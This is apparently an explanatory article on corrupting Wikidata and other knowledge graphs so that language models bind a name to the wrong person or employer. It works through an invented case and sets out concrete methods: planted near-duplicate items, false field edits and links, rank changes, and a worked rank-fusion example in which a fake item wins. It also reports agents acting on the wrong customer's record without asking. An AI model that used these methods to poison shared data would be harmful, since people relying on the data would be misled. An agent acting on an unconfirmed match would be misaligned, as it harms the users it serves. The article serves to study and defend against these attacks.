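# Entity-graph spoofing: how corrupted knowledge bases make language models misidentify people and organisations

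## What is entity-graph spoofing, and how does a knowledge base reach a chatbot's answer?

Entity-graph spoofing is the corruption of the structured records that machines use to identify who or what a name refers to, so that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini) attaches the name to the wrong person, organisation or claim. The attacker changes what the model reads without altering the model. These records are stored in databases like Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained sister project of Wikipedia, and Google's Knowledge Graph, which supplies the fact boxes beside Google's search results.

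In an invented example, two women share the name Clara Whitmoor. One is a toxicologist at a public laboratory, the Harrow Bay Institute, and the other lobbies for Veldane Chemicals, whose products the laboratory tests. A journalist asks a chatbot who employs the toxicologist Clara Whitmoor, and the chatbot answers Veldane Chemicals. Each woman is an entity, a particular person as distinct from the name she shares. Entity resolution is deciding which of them a given "Clara Whitmoor" refers to. The chatbot's answer is a false binding, a name attached to the wrong employer. The chatbot may have picked the wrong woman, or picked the right one and read a false record.

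The term "entity spoofing" appears mainly in consultants' writing, so searching the research literature for it will probably miss most of the relevant evidence. Undercover.co.id's *Entity Spoofing & Answer Hijack* defines it as leading an AI system to "recognize, merge, or prioritize a false or misleading entity", and counts fake reviews and content farms among the means, but it reports no incident or measurement. Researchers use other terms. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, by Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues, presents a detector for what it calls vandalism in Wikidata. Researchers who plant false facts in a graph to see whether a question-answering system repeats them call this poisoning. Matching names to records is called entity linking or entity disambiguation, and *AGNUS LLM*, by Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025), describes disambiguation as linking ambiguous mentions in text to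 entries in a knowledge base.

### Inside a Wikidata item

The smallest unit of such a record is the triple, a fact in the form (entity, relation, value), such as (Clara Whitmoor, employer, Harrow Bay Institute). A knowledge base is a database of entities and the triples that relate them. People also call it a knowledge graph because the value of one triple can be an entity with its own triples, so software can follow links from Whitmoor to her institute and then to the institute's owner.

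Wikidata is the largest open example. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) puts it at about 119 million entries, with some 24,000 volunteers contributing each month. Wikidata gives each entity a page, which it calls an item. The toxicologist's might look like this:

| Part | What her item holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number beginning with Q | Keeps her apart from the lobbyist, whose item has a different number |
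| Label | Clara Whitmoor | Gives the main name in each language |
| Description | British toxicologist | Separates her, in a short phrase, from others with the same label |
| Aliases | C. J. Whitmoor, Clara Jane Whitmoor | Let a search find her under other names |
| Statements | Instance of: human. Occupation: toxicologist. Employer: Harrow Bay Institute | Record the facts, each as a property and a value |
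| Qualifiers | Start time: 2014, on the employer statement | Limit or detail a single statement |
| References | The institute's staff page | Show where the editor found the fact |
| Rank | Normal, on the employer statement | Sorts statements into preferred, normal and deprecated |
| Sitelinks | Her article in the English Wikipedia | Tie the item to Wikipedia |

Some Wikidata qualifiers only add information, but others restrict when or where a statement holds, and removing them changes its meaning. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write a statement as (s, p, v)[q₁ : v₁, …, qₙ : vₙ], where s is the subject, p the property, v its value, and the bracket holds the qualifying pairs. One of their examples is the actor George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, which lasted from 1960 to 1965. Suppose the toxicologist spent one summer at Veldane as a student.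 Her item could then truthfully contain (Clara Whitmoor, employer, Veldane Chemicals)[start time : 2009, end time : 2009]. Without the dates, this statement would be the same as the journalist's false answer. About a fifth of Wikidata's statements had qualifiers at the start of 2025, or 332 million out of 1.62 billion.

Editors also expect a statement to have at least one reference, but the software will save a statement without one.

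Ranks determine which of several values a system reads. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow searching in GraphQL by best rank* defines three: preferred, for the most current statement or the one that best represents consensus; normal, the default; and deprecated, for known errors. The "best" statements for a property are the preferred ones or, if there are none, the normal ones. Developers call the best values without their qualifiers or references "truthy". So if somebody adds Veldane as a preferred employer and leaves Harrow Bay at normal rank, software that reads only truthy values gets only Veldane, although the correct statement is still on the page.

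### Three ways to give Whitmoor the wrong employer

One way is to leave her item untouched and create a near-duplicate, a new item for a toxicologist named Clara Whitmoor whose employer is Veldane. This takes little effort, since anyone can create a new item with its own Q-number, according to guidance from the University of Edinburgh. But the new item has no effect until a system looking up the name picks it over the real one, which depends on how the system ranks candidates.

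A field edit changes the real item instead. The attacker replaces the employer, rewrites the description, or adds an alias. If the employer is changed, the system can still resolve the name to the right woman but read a false fact from her record. The edit has to last until somebody's software fetches or copies it. False aliases and descriptions can also lead a system to the wrong item, because systems use these fields to find items. If the lobbyist's item were given the description "British toxicologist", systems would start to match it to questions about her namesake.

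An attacker can also add a false link between real entities. Suppose the attacker edits the Harrow Bay Institute's item to say that its parent organisation is Veldane Chemicals. Both organisations exist, and Whitmoor's own item is correct. A system that follows the links from Whitmoor to the institute and from the institute to its parent will still conclude that Veldane ultimately employs her. The attack works only on questions whose answer depends on the false link. Wikidata stores links as statements, so the distinction between adding a false link and editing a field is partly a matter of classification. The practical difference is that checking Whitmoor's item won't reveal the error.

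All of this also happens by accident. Pellizzari di San Girolamo (2023), in *Conflations and duplications in Wikidata items*, divides accidental errors into conflations, where one item describes two people, and duplications, where two items describe one person. Conflation is more likely when namesakes lived at the same time and worked in the same field, like the paper's example of two geologists who taught at the same university in the same period. As of July 2023, bots had made 55% of Wikidata edits and 60% of new items. If an outside database has already mixed up two people, a bot that copies from it copies the error too. People using semi-automatic tools make the same kind of error. An editor uploading Veldane's staff list might accept the tool's suggested match for "Clara Whitmoor" and mistakenly list Veldane as the toxicologist's employer. Editors who notice a confusable pair can add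 a "different from" statement to warn others not to merge the two.

Nobody knows how common such errors are. Pellizzari di San Girolamo found no method that detects them with certainty, and instead suggests counting cases where one Wikidata item has two identifiers from the same outside catalogue, or two items share one identifier. For VIAF, a catalogue of names that libraries maintain jointly, there were 70,566 such cases and 3.2 million items with a VIAF number, or roughly two cases per hundred items. An unknown number of these cases come from mistakes in VIAF rather than Wikidata.

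GDELT Project's *Wikidata, Aging Knowledge Graphs And Expired & Conflicting Attributes* found that even Donald Trump's highly visible Wikidata item listed an Arabic phrase meaning "the American president" as an alias. Software that used the alias could link any Arabic text about the American president to Trump, even when someone else held the office.

An attack differs from an error in intent, which an item does not record. The item's edit history gives clues, such as who made the change and what else they changed, but the false employer looks the same in both cases. However, an attacker chooses the target and can restore the false value after someone removes it.

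### From the record to the answer

The slowest route is through training. The Signpost (2023), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reported on a research project that generated a large body of synthetic sentences in many languages from Wikidata triples. The researchers trained language models on these sentences, partly so that the models would memorise the facts. In this kind of training data, Whitmoor's record becomes a sentence such as "Clara Whitmoor works for Veldane Chemicals". If the sentence has no Q-number, it lacks the only identifier that reliably distinguished the two women.

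That experiment shows the route is possible but provides little evidence about today's commercial models. Their developers do obtain Wikimedia's data. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the foundation's service for heavy users, announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners in January 2026, alongside Google and several smaller firms. However, a supply contract doesn't show whether a Wikidata statement ends up in training text, a search index or a live lookup.

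Google's route is better documented. Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012 and said in 2020 that it held over 500 billion facts about five billion entities. The facts come from hundreds of sources across the web and from open and licensed databases. In that 2020 account, Google names Wikipedia as a common source but does not mention Wikidata, so an edit to Whitmoor's Wikidata item may not go straight into Google's copy. Google Search displays part of the graph in knowledge panels, the boxes of facts about an entity that appear beside or above the results. Google creates a panel automatically when the open web has enough information about the entity.

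Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* (March 2025) lists the Knowledge Graph among the real-time sources available to AI Mode, the part of Google Search that works like a chatbot. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) also covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with ordinary results. It describes the Gemini model behind them as working "in tandem with" existing search systems, including the Knowledge Graph. The May edition, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), repeats this description. Both editions add that Google's training encourages AI Mode's model to retrieve extra facts from sources like the graph.

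Google says outright that AI Mode takes facts from the graph. Its wording for AI Overviews, "in tandem", is weaker. It could mean the same thing, or only that the graph helps to interpret the query. Google does not explain in either edition what happens when the graph and the top web pages disagree about where Whitmoor works.

Wikidata opened a much more direct route in October 2025. On 1 October, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, launched the Wikidata Embedding Project after a year's work with two companies, Jina AI and DataStax. A server also came out that month for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools. According to Wikidata's *MCP* page, the server now offers six tools: two search for items and for properties, two read statements, one shows what class of thing an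 item belongs to, and one runs queries in SPARQL, a language for querying graphs like Wikidata.

With the server connected, the model might handle the journalist's question by searching for "Clara Whitmoor toxicologist" and receiving candidate items with their Q-numbers. It picks one, requests its statements, which arrive as triples, and writes the answer. The quick statement lookup leaves out qualifiers, references and deprecated values, so if the item records that student summer in 2009, the model receives two employers, Harrow Bay and Veldane, with no dates for either. A second tool returns the full detail, and Wikidata recommends it when context matters, but the model may not call it. An accurate item could therefore produce the false binding without an attacker.

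The Embedding Project supplies part of the search. Wikidata's *Vector Database* page describes the process using the item for the novelist Douglas Adams. Software writes out the item's label, description and aliases as a line of text, followed by a list of statements with their qualifiers. An embedding model then converts the text into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The question is also converted into a vector, and the search returns the items whose vectors are closest to it. Because the embedding model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the software splits the statements of a long item into chunks and repeats the label, description and aliases in each one. A corrupted description would therefore affect all of an item's vectors, while a corrupted statement about an employer would affect only the vector for the chunk that contains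 it.

The vectors currently cover the roughly 30 million Wikidata items that have at least one Wikipedia article, and they come from a September 2024 copy of Wikidata. A near-duplicate Whitmoor created this week therefore has no vector. A keyword search of Wikidata runs in parallel, but the documentation is unclear about what happens to a match that has no vector. An edit to a field does not have to wait for the vectors to be updated if developers follow the suggested design, in which the vector search only finds the Q-number and the application then fetches the latest statements from Wikidata.

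That design is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents or facts when a question is asked and gives them to the model with the question. When the system retrieves triples from an existing knowledge graph, researchers call it KG-RAG. A KG-RAG system matches the names in the question to entities, collects the triples around them, sometimes across several links, and adds those triples to the model's context. Wikidata's page uses the name GraphRAG for its own version, but that name is better kept for systems in which a model first builds the graph from text. KG-RAG is the route most exposed to a false link because it finds facts by following links.

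Wikimedia Deutschland says this will reduce wrong answers by letting models draw on "verified data", which is plausible for a model that would otherwise guess. According to Wikidata's page, contributors also "will have a stronger impact on generative AI" because Wikidata represents each statement only once, however popular the subject. That applies equally to contributors who lie. A false employer on Whitmoor's Wikidata item may have nothing to contradict it, while a false claim on a web page competes with every other page about her.

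### What the other companies disclose

Little public evidence shows how chatbots other than Google's use knowledge bases, and confusion over the word "grounding" makes it seem that there is more. Hartzer.it.com's *Entity Grounding and the Knowledge Graph* (2026), a consultant's review of the companies' documentation, points out that the word has two meanings. Google's and Microsoft's developer documents use it for anchoring an answer in retrieved web pages. Marketers confuse this with matching a name to a database record and conclude that a company needs such a record to appear in AI answers, though no operator has said so.

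The review states that Google never connected AI Overviews with the Knowledge Graph, but Google's March 2025 document shows otherwise, so the review's other negative findings about companies may also have gaps. It found that Perplexity documents nothing about entities, and that Microsoft asks website owners for clear and consistent entity names but does not require a knowledge base record for anything. Anthropic's protocol lets a user connect a model to Wikidata, but this is not evidence that Claude, Anthropic's own model, consults Wikidata when nobody has connected it.

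OpenAI (2026) states in its release notes that, since 30 January 2026, ChatGPT's answers have highlighted important people, places, products and ideas, and that tapping a highlight opens a panel of "key facts and trusted sources". OpenAI does not name a knowledge base there. Berry (2026), in *ChatGPT Entities and AI Knowledge Panels*, examined the hidden data behind the highlights and found that each had a category and a short "disambiguation" phrase. For the company Salesforce, the phrase was always "cloud software company". Highlights still appeared when Berry told ChatGPT not to search the web. Berry infers that OpenAI keeps a private knowledge graph, built partly from snapshots of Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph.

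The observation is useful, but the inference is weak because a model could give a famous company the same three-word label every time without a database behind it. Berry's only evidence against live lookups is that OpenClaw, a new AI tool, got no highlight despite having entries in both Wikidata and Google's graph. A simple threshold for prominence would also produce that result. Berry's firm sells tracking of how brands appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in the feature mattering. More consequentially, Berry reports that opening a panel sends ChatGPT a new question containing the stored phrase. If so, and if ChatGPT had somehow stored "chemicals lobbyist" as the phrase for the toxicologist, every panel about her would start from that description.

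## How does a system choose between entities with the same name, and how can a near-duplicate win?

Software usually resolves a name in two steps. It first finds candidates, the recorded entities that the name could refer to, then ranks them and picks the best match. Ranking can't recover the right entity if the first step misses it. Even when the right entity is a candidate, it can lose to one that looks like a better match, as someone who creates a near-duplicate hopes it will.

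Noullet and colleagues illustrate the steps with the sentence "Mika left his mark on Grand Prix history." Their system sends the name to a lookup service, which returns a racing driver, a singer, a football club called F.C. Mika and an entry called R. Mika. A language model then reads the sentence and the list and picks the driver.

There, the system could use the words around the name to choose. Popularity helps when there is little context, because someone who types only a name probably means the most famous person or thing with that name. A system can also use type, the class of thing an entity belongs to, so a question about a person's employer rules out the football club. All of these clues are much weaker for telling the toxicologist Clara Whitmoor from a near-duplicate. Both records are for a human, both descriptions mention toxicology, and popularity helps only if the system has some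 measure on which a new record scores low.

The model that makes the choice may also see very little of each record. One prompt in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives the model an entity with a description, then lettered options that each have only a label and a description. The last option is "None of above", and the model returns only a letter. If an attacker has planted a near-duplicate among the options, the model judges it by a label and description that the attacker wrote.

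Noullet and colleagues measured how much the form of the candidates matters. Using a small open model from Mistral, their system averaged an F1 score (a standard accuracy measure, here out of 100) of 86.9 across six test sets when the candidates appeared as web addresses. It averaged 76.7 with labels, 73.5 with descriptions and 67.9 with types. The addresses came from Wikipedia and from DBpedia, a database derived from it, and they contain readable titles that differ between namesakes. A Q-number is just as unique but gives a model almost no information about the entity. If two candidates both appear as "Clara Whitmoor, British toxicologist" with different Q-numbers, the model can tell only that they are separate records.

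How soon a new record can become a candidate depends on the system. *OpenTapioca* (2019) presented an entity linker that learns from Wikidata alone and can follow its edits in real time. This helps it cover new people, but it could also offer a near-duplicate as a candidate soon after somebody creates it. A linker that works from a snapshot can't offer the new record until its operator replaces the snapshot.

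### How Wikidata's search merges two lists

Wikidata's vector database is a useful case because its developers document how it merges vector and keyword search results into one list.

According to Wikidata's documentation, the keyword search drops common words like "the" and joins the rest with OR, so an item needs to match only one of them. A search for "Clara Whitmoor toxicologist" can return other Claras and other toxicologists. An older description in Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata MCP* lists labels, aliases and descriptions as the fields searched. Wikimedia Deutschland's *WikidataSearch*, the guide to the search software, shows that the keyword half of the search queries the live Wikidata site, so it can find an item created the same day.

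Developers who use the search directly can restrict it to a type, such as humans. The search tool that Wikidata offers to language models through its MCP server accepts only a query and a language, so a chatbot connected that way can't filter by type and has to check an item's type afterwards.

To merge the lists, the software uses reciprocal rank fusion. Wikidata's documentation credits the method to a 2009 paper by Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher, and conference slides by the database company Aerospike (2024) write out the formula:

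score(item) = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

The sum runs over the lists that contain the item, rank is the item's position in each list, and k is a constant, typically 60. With k = 60, first place in a list adds 1/61 to the item's score and second place adds 1/62. These values are close together, so an item gains far more from appearing in a second list than from moving up a few places in one.

Suppose a model searches for the bare name "Clara Whitmoor", and three items match: the real toxicologist, a near-duplicate of her, and the lobbyist. Suppose also that all three have vectors, and that they come out in this order:

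| Item | Vector search | Keyword search | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 2nd | 1st | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.03252 |
| Real toxicologist | 1st | 3rd | 1/61 + 1/63 | 0.03227 |
| Lobbyist | 3rd | 2nd | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.03200 |

The near-duplicate wins by 0.00026. It and the real item each rank first in one list, so the result depends on the other list, where the near-duplicate ranks second and the real item third. A third entity with the same name can decide the result, as the lobbyist does here. If the lobbyist had not ranked between them in the keyword list, the two would have tied.

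The formula also ignores how far apart the items' scores are in each list. The real item's vector may be far closer to the question than the near-duplicate's, but first place still scores 1/61 and second place 1/62. An attacker's near-duplicate can therefore be a distant second in one search and still win overall if the real item ranks a few places below it in the other.

This example assumes that the keyword results keep their own order when the software merges the lists, which the documentation leaves unclear. According to the documentation, the software gives each keyword result a similarity score from the vector database "so that they can be ranked alongside vector-search results". If the software re-sorts the keyword list by that score before merging, the real item would come first in both lists and win.

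Two optional settings could also change the outcome. One is reranking, in which another model processes the question together with each item's text and reorders the results. It is slower and off by default. It might move the real item back to the top, but a convincing description written for the first search would also help the fake item during reranking.

Language can also favour the established item. Wikimedia Deutschland keeps separate vectors for English, French, Arabic and German, and a search across all languages merges a list from each. An established item with text in all four languages could collect points from four lists, while a near-duplicate with only an English label and description would probably do worse. However, the tool for language models searches in English unless the model specifies otherwise, so this advantage often won't apply.

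### What keeps most new duplicates out

A near-duplicate created today would not have the vector it has in the example, because the vectors come from the September 2024 snapshot and cover only items with a Wikipedia article.

It is less clear what happens to a keyword result that has no vector. The current documentation says only that the software matches keyword results against the vector database to score them. An earlier version, from spring 2026, hints that such a result stays in the list. It describes the keyword search as a way to find items "not well represented in the vector space" and the merging step as covering items that appear in either list. The software guide hints at the same thing, since the search labels each result as coming from the vector search, the keyword search or both. But an item can have a vector and still miss the vector search's top results, so a "keyword only"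 label doesn't prove that items without vectors stay in the list.

Either way, the near-duplicate does badly against a real item that has a vector. If the software drops results without vectors, the near-duplicate disappears. If it keeps them, the near-duplicate appears in only one list and can score at most 1/61, or 0.01639. The real item from the example scores almost twice that, and even an item in 50th place on both lists would score more, at 2/110, or 0.01818. With k at 60, any item within the first 61 places on both lists beats an item that is on only one.

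That protects the toxicologist, who has a Wikipedia article, but not the subjects of the roughly three quarters of Wikidata items that lack one. In Stack Overflow's podcast interview *Even GenAI uses Wikipedia as a source* (2026), the project's lead, Philippe Saade, explained that many of these items describe scientific articles. The rest presumably include many minor researchers, local officials and small companies. If one of them acquires a near-duplicate, neither item has a vector, so the keyword search alone determines which comes first, if it returns them at all.

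The protection also depends on vector search, and when that is unavailable, Wikidata's tool for language models uses keyword search alone. In the worked example, keyword search would rank the near-duplicate first, the lobbyist second and the real toxicologist third.

Saade described the Wikipedia requirement as a choice for the test phase, which keeps the database to a manageable size and to general knowledge. The developers did not design it as a defence either. He said the team was considering periodic updates to the vectors. He also suggested that it might be better to include poorly maintained items, because editors could then find them and fill in what is missing. That is a sensible reason, but the change would also let in obscure near-duplicates.

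Wikidata recommends a different procedure for linking names in a text to items. The software collects candidates by keyword, compares each candidate's vector with the vector of the surrounding text, and picks the closest. It starts with keywords rather than a vector search of the whole database because the sentence around a name is often about something else. The final choice doesn't use reciprocal rank fusion. A near-duplicate that has a vector wins if its text is closer to the context than the real item's, however well known the real person is. Without a vector, it presumably gets no score.

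### What language models do with two matching names

The entity that ranks first in the search results won't necessarily appear in the answer, because the model may read several candidates before it picks one. The spring version of Wikidata's documentation said that reranking is generally unnecessary for retrieval-augmented generation because the order of the results doesn't matter there. The current version no longer includes this remark.

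Noullet and colleagues found that the order of the candidates can greatly affect the results. They had three open models disambiguate the same test set ten times, shuffling the same candidates each time. The F1 score differed between the best and worst shuffles by 11.2 points for Mistral, 13.5 for Llama 3 and 15.2 for Qwen. Those figures come from a special setting in which the system picks the candidate the model is most confident in. In two runs of the ordinary setting, the scores differed by 3.7 points on average. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about today's large models.

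The same paper removes the effect by making the model process every candidate as though it were in the same position, and by preventing the candidates from influencing one another. This worked in every shuffle, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers using a commercial model through its public interface don't have.

Popularity also affects how a model interprets an ambiguous name. In *Behavioral Testing*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as Apple, Jaguar and Nike, that can mean either a company or something else. After checking that the models knew both meanings, the researchers asked questions such as "Provide the founding year for Apple", where only the requested fact shows which meaning is intended. The models answered 80% of these questions correctly, and 90.5% when the wording specified the meaning, as in "company Apple".

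Accuracy was 85.4% when the question concerned the meaning a model preferred, which tended to be the one more popular on Wikipedia, and 74.5% when it concerned the other. Spelling out the entity's type raised accuracy to 99.0% on preferred meanings but only to 85.1% on the others, so the models still did worse on the less familiar entity when no ambiguity was left. Sedova and colleagues interpret the original gap as a bias towards preferred readings, but much of it probably reflects gaps in the models' knowledge of the less familiar entity rather than confusion over which one was meant.

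These models are now old, and a fruit and a company are easier to tell apart than two women with the same name and related jobs. More recent work supports the part about knowledge, though. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things, without letting them search. Each question gave a name and a short context, such as a role and an employer. A model got credit only for a specific, correct fact beyond that context, and a biography of a namesake did not count.

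On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, but only 40% recognised a working researcher and 12% a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Li and Shi did not test ambiguity, since the context told the models which person to describe. But the results suggest that a model has often learned nothing about somebody like Whitmoor that would contradict a false record. For such people, the choice between candidates depends almost entirely on the search results.

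The newest evidence concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things like cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name equally well. The right response was to ask which one the user meant. The researchers varied only the search results and recorded how often the agent went ahead without asking. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

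| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record, when only one existed | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two records, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first, from a tool whose description mentions this limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
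| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models never made the mistake when the search results showed both records or said how many there were. When the results gave a count of two, the models always opened the second record and then did not act. When the results gave no sign of the second record, the models acted almost as often as when only one existed.

Zhao and colleagues give a simple proof that no improvement in the model can fix that last problem. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent must behave the same in both cases until it asks the user. It could ask every time, but then it would also ask when there was nothing to resolve. In practice small details may differ between the two cases, and the proof shows that the agent's behaviour can differ only as much as what it sees differs.

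The number of candidates a knowledge base passes to the model therefore matters. Wikidata's search can return up to 50 items, so a model that uses it would normally see both Whitmoors. If a developer passes on only the top result, the model is in the situation described in the second row of the table. In the worked example, it would receive the near-duplicate, with no sign that a real toxicologist exists.

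The wording of the request matters too. When the user added that there was only one matching record, but the search found two, a group of 18 earlier models went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65%. A journalist who asks about "the toxicologist Clara Whitmoor" also implies that there is only one, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether that phrasing has a similar effect.

They also added a second customer to tau-bench, a standard test in which agents handle requests to a shop. The new customer had the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

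Asking the user works well in these tests because people know which flight or account is theirs. It would also work for two real namesakes, since the journalist can say whether she means the toxicologist or the lobbyist. It works much less well for a near-duplicate, because both records appear to describe the toxicologist and the journalist doesn't know which Q-number is genuine.

No well-known experiment seems to have measured this directly by adding duplicate items to Wikidata and recording how deployed chatbots answer, though one may exist. It would be hard to do responsibly because it would involve planting false records in a database that other people rely on. The tests above cover parts of the process, including order, popularity and the response to two matching records. It is unknown how often a near-duplicate would get through the whole process on a live service.

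### Wrong matches without an attacker

Systems also confuse namesakes when nobody is trying to make them. The research project Knowing Machines describes how Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran, searched for his own name on Microsoft's Bing and found a short summary that mixed his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle. The second man, whose first name is spelled slightly differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

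Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for defamation, asking for money and the permanent removal of the false information from Bing's results. In 2024 the federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, so it did not decide whether Microsoft was liable for the summary.

The case shows that a live service made this kind of error, and that it was serious enough for the victim to go to court, but not where the error arose. Bing might have matched both men to one record, or it might have retrieved web pages about each of them and let the model blend the text. If the model blended the text, accurate Wikidata items for both men would not have prevented the error.

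A model can also give the wrong web address for a company. In 2025, the security firm Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands, using ordinary questions from somebody who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. The correct brand owned 64 of the domains, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The firm's headline figure of 34% is the share of domains that the brands did not own.

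Netcraft's 34% figure counts different domains rather than answers, so it doesn't support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site that the brand doesn't own. If a model gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its domains would be wrong but only 1% of its answers. The share of wrong answers could therefore be far below 34%. Netcraft sells protection against fake sites, so it has a commercial interest in a higher estimate.

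The inactive domains are still dangerous because a criminal could register one and wait for a chatbot to send visitors. Netcraft found that smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, which fits the pattern that models know less about less famous entities. It also found that when the AI search engine Perplexity was asked for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link in its answer was a live fake page hosted on Google's free website service.

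The GPT-4.1 models are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical. The results also don't involve a knowledge base. The models linked a brand to a wrong URL from memory, and Perplexity took one from the web. An official website recorded on a company's Wikidata item could prevent such an error if the record was correct and the system looked it up.

### Broad aliases, duplicates and merged people

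Accidental errors in the knowledge base affect the same two steps. An alias that is too broad makes an item a candidate for names that don't belong to it. For example, the GDELT Project found the Arabic phrase for "the American president" among Donald Trump's aliases. The phrase was missing from the item for Joe Biden, who held the office at the time, and from the Arabic names for the office itself. It was also the main Arabic label of *The American President*, a film from 1995.

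Software that looked up the phrase could therefore find Trump and a film, but not the president or the presidency. A filter that kept only humans would have removed the film and left Trump as the obvious choice. An alias like this affects all of an item's vectors in Wikidata's vector database, just as a corrupted description does.

The error is also hard to notice now because Trump returned to office in January 2025, so software that used the alias would usually identify the right man in current news. It would still mislabel Arabic reports from Biden's term, and the alias will be wrong again under the next president if it remains.

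Unlike a new near-duplicate, an accidental duplicate can already have a vector. Suppose the English Wikipedia's article about Whitmoor links to one item and the German article links to another, because nobody noticed that both items describe the same woman. Both items meet the requirement for a vector, and both may have existed in September 2024. If they did, the worked example applies in full. One item may be well maintained while the other still lists an employer she left years ago, and a small difference in rank determines which one a system reads first. Someone who wanted to mislead the system could also edit the neglected item instead of creating a new one.

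Editors normally fix a duplicate by merging the two items. On Wikidata, this moves the contents of one item into the other and turns the old Q-number into a redirect. Merging stops the records from competing, but it can also spread an error. If an editor merges a malicious near-duplicate into the real Whitmoor item without checking it, the false claim that she works for Veldane becomes part of the real item.

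A wrongful merge does more damage than a duplicate. Suppose an editor mistakes the toxicologist and the lobbyist for one person and merges their items. The surviving item lists both occupations and both employers. Any system that looks up either woman retrieves this item, and no correct candidate remains. Better ranking can't help, and neither can a model that asks for clarification when there are two matches, because there is now only one. Databases that stored the old Q-number are also redirected to the mixed record.

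Editors can try to prevent such merges with Wikidata's "different from" property. Ideally, they add it to both women's items, so that each points to the other. Patrolling editors can use the property when they review a proposed merge, though it doesn't explain how the two women differ.

The "different from" statement may do little for the vector search, which represents a linked item by its label. The text behind the toxicologist's vector would be headed "Clara Whitmoor" and would include "different from: Clara Whitmoor". The statement could be more useful to a model that reads the item's statements directly, because it shows that a second person has the same name. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models always looked at a second record when a count revealed it. Nobody has tested whether they would also follow a "different from" statement, but it would be easy to try.

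## What happens when someone edits a field of a real entity?

A system can pick the right Clara Whitmoor and still answer wrongly if somebody has changed her item. An attacker who edits a real item doesn't have to outrank it, because the false value comes with the item's Q-number, its Wikipedia article and its place in the search results. But more people watch well-known items, so edits to them may not last long.

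The damage an edit does depends on the field. A living person's item has no date of death, and software generally treats the blank as a sign that the person is alive. Adding a false date changes the answers to several questions, including how old the person is and whether they still hold their job. The item also has no true date of death to contradict the false one.

The fields for employer, party membership and political ideology work differently because they can hold several true values, so a false entry just makes the list longer. Software that checks only the type of a value will accept Veldane Chemicals as Whitmoor's employer, since Veldane is a company with employees.

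An official website matters because people act on it. If somebody replaces the web address on a bank's item, a chatbot that looks it up could send customers to a fake login page even if everything else it says about the bank is right. A description mostly affects which entity a system picks. Each item has only one description per language, so an editor has to overwrite it rather than add another. Descriptions also have no ranks or references.

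### Adding a value and replacing one

If an editor changes Whitmoor's employer from Harrow Bay to Veldane, the true value disappears from the current version of her item, and software that reads the item afterwards gets only the false one. If the editor instead adds Veldane as a second statement, the two values have equal rank unless someone changes it, and an ordinary query returns both.

Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page uses Barack Obama's daughters as an example of equal ranks. Malia and Sasha both have normal rank as values for "child" because neither is more correct than the other. If a true and a false employer have equal ranks, Wikidata's query service likewise returns both, in no guaranteed order unless the query specifies one.

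A program that keeps only the first value could therefore report either employer. A language model that receives both might well mention both, since people often have two jobs. For Whitmoor, that would be almost as bad as naming Veldane alone, because her institute tests Veldane's products and the answer would suggest a conflict of interest.

An ordinary query returns only the best-ranked values, so ranks can change the result. Developers can also query for all statements, with their ranks. The table shows what each kind of query returns after different edits. Harrow Bay starts as the only employer in every row, and its rank is normal in all but the last.

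| Edit to Whitmoor's item | Ordinary query | Query for all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Veldane replaces Harrow Bay | Veldane | Veldane |
| Veldane added at normal rank | Both | Both |
| Veldane added at preferred rank | Veldane | Both, with ranks |
| Veldane added at normal rank, Harrow Bay marked deprecated | Veldane | Both, with ranks |
| Veldane added at normal rank, Harrow Bay already preferred | Harrow Bay | Both, with ranks |

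Of these edits, only replacement hides the true employer from both kinds of query. After the others, a developer who requests all the statements can see two employers listed. To find a replaced value, the developer has to check the item's edit history.

In the last row, the preferred rank protects the true value, but many correct values don't have that rank. The help page recommends it for the current value among several, such as a city's present mayor, and describes it as pointless when a property has only one value. Whitmoor's record may therefore be safer if she has changed jobs than if she has spent her whole career at Harrow Bay. The protection also fails if the attacker changes the ranks.

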